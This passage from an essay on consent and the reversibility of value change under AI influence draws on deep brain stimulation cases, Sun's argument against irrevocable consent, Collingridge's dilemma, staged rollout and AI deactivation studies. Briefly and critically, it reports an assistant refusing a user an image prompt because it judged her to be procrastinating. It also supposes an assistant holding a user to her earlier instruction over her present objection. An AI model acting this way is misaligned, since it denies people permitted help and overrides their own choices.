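Pugh discusses a patient whose device relieved his symptoms but made him manic and incapable of making decisions. He could move acceptably with the current on but would have to live on a psychiatric ward, while with it off his mind was clear but he was so disabled that he would need a nursing home. His doctors switched the device off before asking him which he preferred, and he chose to have it on. He had already lived in both states, so he did not face the usual difficulty with transformative experiences (see Section 3).

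Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking patients with such devices about later treatments twice, once with the current on and once with it off. In one invented case, a woman with bowel cancer turns down a difficult operation while the device is lowering her mood, but feels able to face it when the device is off. She is legally competent both times. Her doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. They could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again, or redesign the treatments until she makes the same choice either way.

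The same method could help Ines. The company could ask her in December whether she wants the coaching to continue and why, pause it for a month, ask again, and then show her both sets of reasons. If her answers differed, she would learn something she had missed during a year of being content with the coaching.

If the two answers agreed, the result would be harder to interpret. Meier and D'Sa point out that a patient has no neutral state from which to compare them, and that switching off the stimulation never fully restores the earlier person, who did not have the patient's present memories. An assistant's influence also probably lasts much longer than that of an electric current, so Ines might give the same answer only because a month is too short for the influence to fade. Even the effects of stimulation may become irreversible over time. Pugh cites patients whose improvement persisted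 without the current after more than four and a half years of treatment, whereas an earlier study had not found this after six months. A company that wanted an informative answer would therefore schedule the first pause early.

### Consent that a person cannot take back

Ines might try to give up the option of reversing the change by telling the company in January to continue whatever she says later. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent of this kind does not work, at least for serious interference with a person's body. Sun starts from a video that went viral in 2013, in which a woman called Jessica stands at the edge of a canyon, about to swing into a hundred-metre fall. Earlier that day she told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she could not make herself jump. Now she repeatedly tells him not to push her, but he does. Afterwards she is glad, but Sun thinks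 he seriously wronged her.

One of Sun's two arguments is that people need to know more when the stakes are higher, and giving up the right to withdraw raises the stakes, just as shoppers look harder at a jumper if the shop takes no returns. Jessica could have learned everything about canyon swings without learning how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares this to promising to wear a certain dress, unaltered, to a gala a year from now. A woman may know all about the dress but not whether she will be pregnant by then or whether her taste will have changed.

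Sun's other argument is that consent protects not only considered choices but also the body, as the place where a person's inner experience meets the outside world. On this view, terror matters morally even when it clouds someone's judgement, so a refusal made in terror still counts. Sun therefore disagrees with Dougherty, who thinks a surgeon may ignore a patient's pleas to stop if the patient agreed beforehand to an operation without anaesthetic. Sun accepts that doctors may sometimes override a refusal, for example to prevent a suicide, but thinks that even then they infringe something and have reason to feel guilty.

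The argument about information also applies to values, arguably with more force. Jessica did not know how she would feel, but the swing was not designed to change what she cared about, whereas coaching is. The argument about the body is harder to apply to values, because Sun limits it to bodily consent and accepts that people can irrevocably give away property. A philosopher could propose a similar protection for the mind, but would have to explain how a conversation invades the mind as an implanted electrode does.

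Sun's conclusion also allows lasting changes. Consent that a person cannot withdraw is different from consent to something that nobody can undo. People validly agree to amputations, and a surgeon who stops when told to has respected their right to withdraw, even though the limb will not grow back. So Ines may agree to a permanent change in what she values. Sun adds that supposedly irrevocable consent is valid until the person revokes it, so her January instruction would cover the coaching only until the day she objected.

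The speed of a change therefore matters. If a pill permanently removed Ines's ambition in one evening, her right to withdraw would be useless once she had swallowed it, so she would need to know a great deal beforehand. With coaching, she can learn as she goes and withdraw on any day, but the coaching can wear away her wish to withdraw. Sun's arguments protect someone who objects, as Jessica did, but in December Ines has no objection.

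They would have helped her in June if she had had doubts. Sun holds that the standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for revoking it low, for much the same reason that Dougherty lets a present refusal prevail. An assistant that replied, "You're tired today, and in January you asked me to keep going," would be reversing those standards. Yang found public reports of assistants doing much the same, including one that refused a user another image prompt because it had decided the user was procrastinating.

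Sun also discusses Parfit's case of a young nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to grow conservative. He signs a document leaving his future inheritance to the peasants, gives his wife alone the power to revoke it, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Sun thinks the wife is really torn between two loyalties, and that the nobleman lacked full authority to bind a later self whose values might differ. A company holding Ines's January instructions would be in the wife's position, except that it would also have helped change her values and would earn more from one decision than the other.

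### When a society cannot go back

Ines can return to singing only if other people have kept a choir going. A society's ability to reverse a change in its values likewise depends largely on skills, institutions and examples that no individual controls.

Skills disappear when people stop practising and teaching them, but AI does not always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed some of 211 undergraduates to use AI tools and barred others from using them. The students with access learned more, and a smaller advantage remained about a week later, when nobody could use the tools. They had mostly asked the AI to explain concepts. Someone who has an assistant make her decisions gets no such practice, and results after a week are weak evidence of what happens over a generation.

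Institutions adapt to what people currently want. A choir's hall becomes a gym, a music school drops its course for conductors, and employers begin to assume that everyone has an AI assistant. Then one person who changes her mind cannot restore the old arrangement, and even a majority would need years to rebuild it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) sets out a dilemma about this from the technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, society often depends on it.

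People can even stop imagining alternatives. Tomas remembers the choir and wants it back, so he lacks only the ability to restore it. A child born after it closed may never learn that it existed. If everyone in Mina's generation grows up with an AI companion, one day nobody will remember a childhood without one, and nobody will want to ban companions even if parliament is free to do so.

### Proposed safeguards

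Some proposals limit how long a permission lasts. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses, which end an AI system's authority to make decisions unless somebody renews it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes certificates that expire, cover only a stated use and lapse automatically if a system drifts outside the rules. Both proposals are about power and safety rather than values, but letting Ines's consent or a town's approval lapse works in the same way (see Sections 5 and 8), and likewise achieves little if renewal becomes routine.

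Gradual introduction addresses Collingridge's dilemma more directly. Van de Poel suggests treating a new technology as an experiment on society, which developers should start on a limited scale and adjust as they learn. Suppose a company wants to offer coaching in 100 towns, and clubs start to close a year after it reaches each town. If the company launches everywhere at once, all 100 towns are a year into the change before anyone sees a problem. If it adds ten towns every three months, only 40 have the coaching when the first clubs close, and 30 of those still have time to react.

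The towns that are still waiting also serve as a comparison group, like those used in American trials of guaranteed income between 1968 and 1982. Without one, nobody could tell whether the clubs closed because of the coaching or because of rising rents. The waiting towns would also preserve conductors and choirs that the others could learn from later. But towns influence one another, and people in the comparison group may resent going without something useful. Van de Poel does not think every affected individual must consent to such an experiment, since that would let any one of them veto something that might benefit everyone.

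A further safeguard is variety among AI systems. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against building one powerful system that follows humanity's combined preferences. They prefer many systems, each following norms for its role that the people concerned have agreed on. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly favours a mixture of public, private and open-source development. If assistants differ, people will keep meeting others who have been influenced by a different assistant.

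Competition alone may not produce this variety. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares how older and newer versions of six model families weigh five values. The weight on autonomy fell in five of the six. Four families from competing companies, GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, all moved towards safety and equity and away from honesty and autonomy. A user who left one of these companies because its assistant had come to respect her choices less would probably find the same trend at another.

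Developers can also make their own decisions easier to revise. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for combining the public's judgements into a model's values that outsiders can audit and developers can update cheaply as opinion changes. It warns that whoever chooses the jury, the questions and the voting rule still influences the outcome, and that the appearance of a democratic process could hide this influence.

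### What people got back when they stopped

Taking a break from a system is the safeguard with the best evidence. In the most useful precedent, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had randomly chosen Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users, blocking more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

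| | Facebook, 2018 | AI assistants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| During the break | More time with family and friends, and more television alone. People were happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news | Slightly less loneliness and more contact with people in person. No clear change in mood |
| After the break | People used Facebook much less and put a lower value on it | People were still less lonely two weeks later. They reported using AI less, but usage records showed no significant difference |

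In one experiment, leaving Facebook undid some of its effects within a month. Participants became less polarised, which suggests that daily use had been maintaining part of their polarisation, although a later experiment, before the 2020 election, found effects on polarisation close to zero. The participants' friends were still on Facebook and political campaigns still relied on it, so the first experiment does not show what a country would recover if everybody left.

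The fall in the value people put on Facebook matters most for consent. They had chosen to use Facebook every day, and a company could have cited that as proof of what they wanted. After four weeks without it, they wanted it less. Their earlier willingness seems to have depended partly on habit, which is a reason to ask Ines to renew her consent after a pause rather than during the coaching.

The experiment with AI assistants comes closer to her situation, and its participants used AI mostly for practical tasks. About 8 per cent of those who commented on the two-week break said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, perhaps because ChatGPT had become a larger part of their routines. The effects were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for loneliness during the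 break, and about 30 per cent of participants did not answer the follow-up survey. Neither experiment measured what people value for its own sake. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend most on an assistant may be the least likely to volunteer.

### Whether the way back blocks moral progress

Critics can object that insisting on reversibility favours whatever values people hold now, including unjust ones. Nobody should want to undo some of the best changes in history. A country that has abolished slavery, for example, does not owe anyone an easy way to restore it.

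AI systems can err by holding people to their past preferences. An assistant that chose Daniel's music from his listening history would never have taken him to hear jazz. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a system that served Bob's starting preferences could keep him a conspiracy theorist. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations in which a population did worse the more strongly its AI systems held to users' past preferences, though systems that updated quickly could offset part of the loss.

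However, most of the safeguards above do not prevent anyone from changing. Pauses, expiry dates and comparison towns let people adopt new values while keeping the old ones available. Only a cap on how far someone may change rules out improvement directly. But delay can harm other people. If an assistant could persuade violent parents to stop hitting their children, introducing it over several years would leave some children at risk for longer. The case for going slowly is therefore weaker when present values are hurting somebody who has no say.

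Ammann goes further and argues that preventing legitimate value change is itself a wrong. A society that systematically or arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would restrict their freedom in two ways. It would subject them to arbitrary power, and it would take away their part in deciding what kind of people they become. Ammann adds three supporting arguments:

- Kant asks us to act as we would want everyone to act. Someone who wants to be free to revise her own values should want the same for others.
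- Rawls asks which rules we would choose without knowing our place in society. People who did not know what values they would start with would want to be able to change them.
- Mill observes that people have often been wrong about what is good. They should live by their best current understanding while protecting their ability to change their minds.

The same wrong can happen without a ban. Ammann thinks that value collapse (see Section 2) can have the same effect, because a precise measure draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. A school that cares about grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then it cannot discover that it has neglected something. An assistant that optimised Ines's life for the goal she chose in January could stop her from growing beyond that goal, just as it could stop her from going back to the choir. The same freedom therefore supports protecting her ability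 to do either.

This leaves open whether better values can excuse an irreversible change. Anyone who thinks that some values are objectively better than others can treat reversibility as a protection against mistakes. On this view, reversibility matters less as a moral question becomes clearer, and a country is right to write the abolition of slavery into its constitution. The risk is misjudging when a question is clear enough, since people who have just changed their minds tend to feel sure. A company that claimed to have improved its users' values would need evidence other than their satisfaction. Even with that evidence, Ammann's objection to the button that turns everyone against war would apply.

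People who doubt that any values are objectively better can call a change an improvement only by somebody's standards, and Ines's standards in January and December disagree about the choir. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a similar gap in their own theory, which cannot determine which changes are improvements without further moral commitments. For the doubter, much of the difference between Ines improving and merely being replaced depends on whether she took part in the change and can still reconsider it. The change therefore stays legitimate only while it can be reversed, however confident anyone is in it. But the doubter also has no reason to treat Ines's January values as special, and so cannot object to new values simply because they are new.

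The two sides can agree about slavery. Enslaved people cannot direct their own lives, so anyone who values the freedom to revise one's values has a reason to rule slavery out permanently. Meat is a harder case. Suppose that AI tutors persuade a whole generation that killing animals for food is wrong. Someone who doubts this might want to keep some farms and butchers going so that later generations could reconsider. Someone convinced that the tutors are right will reply that keeping this option open harms every animal on those farms.
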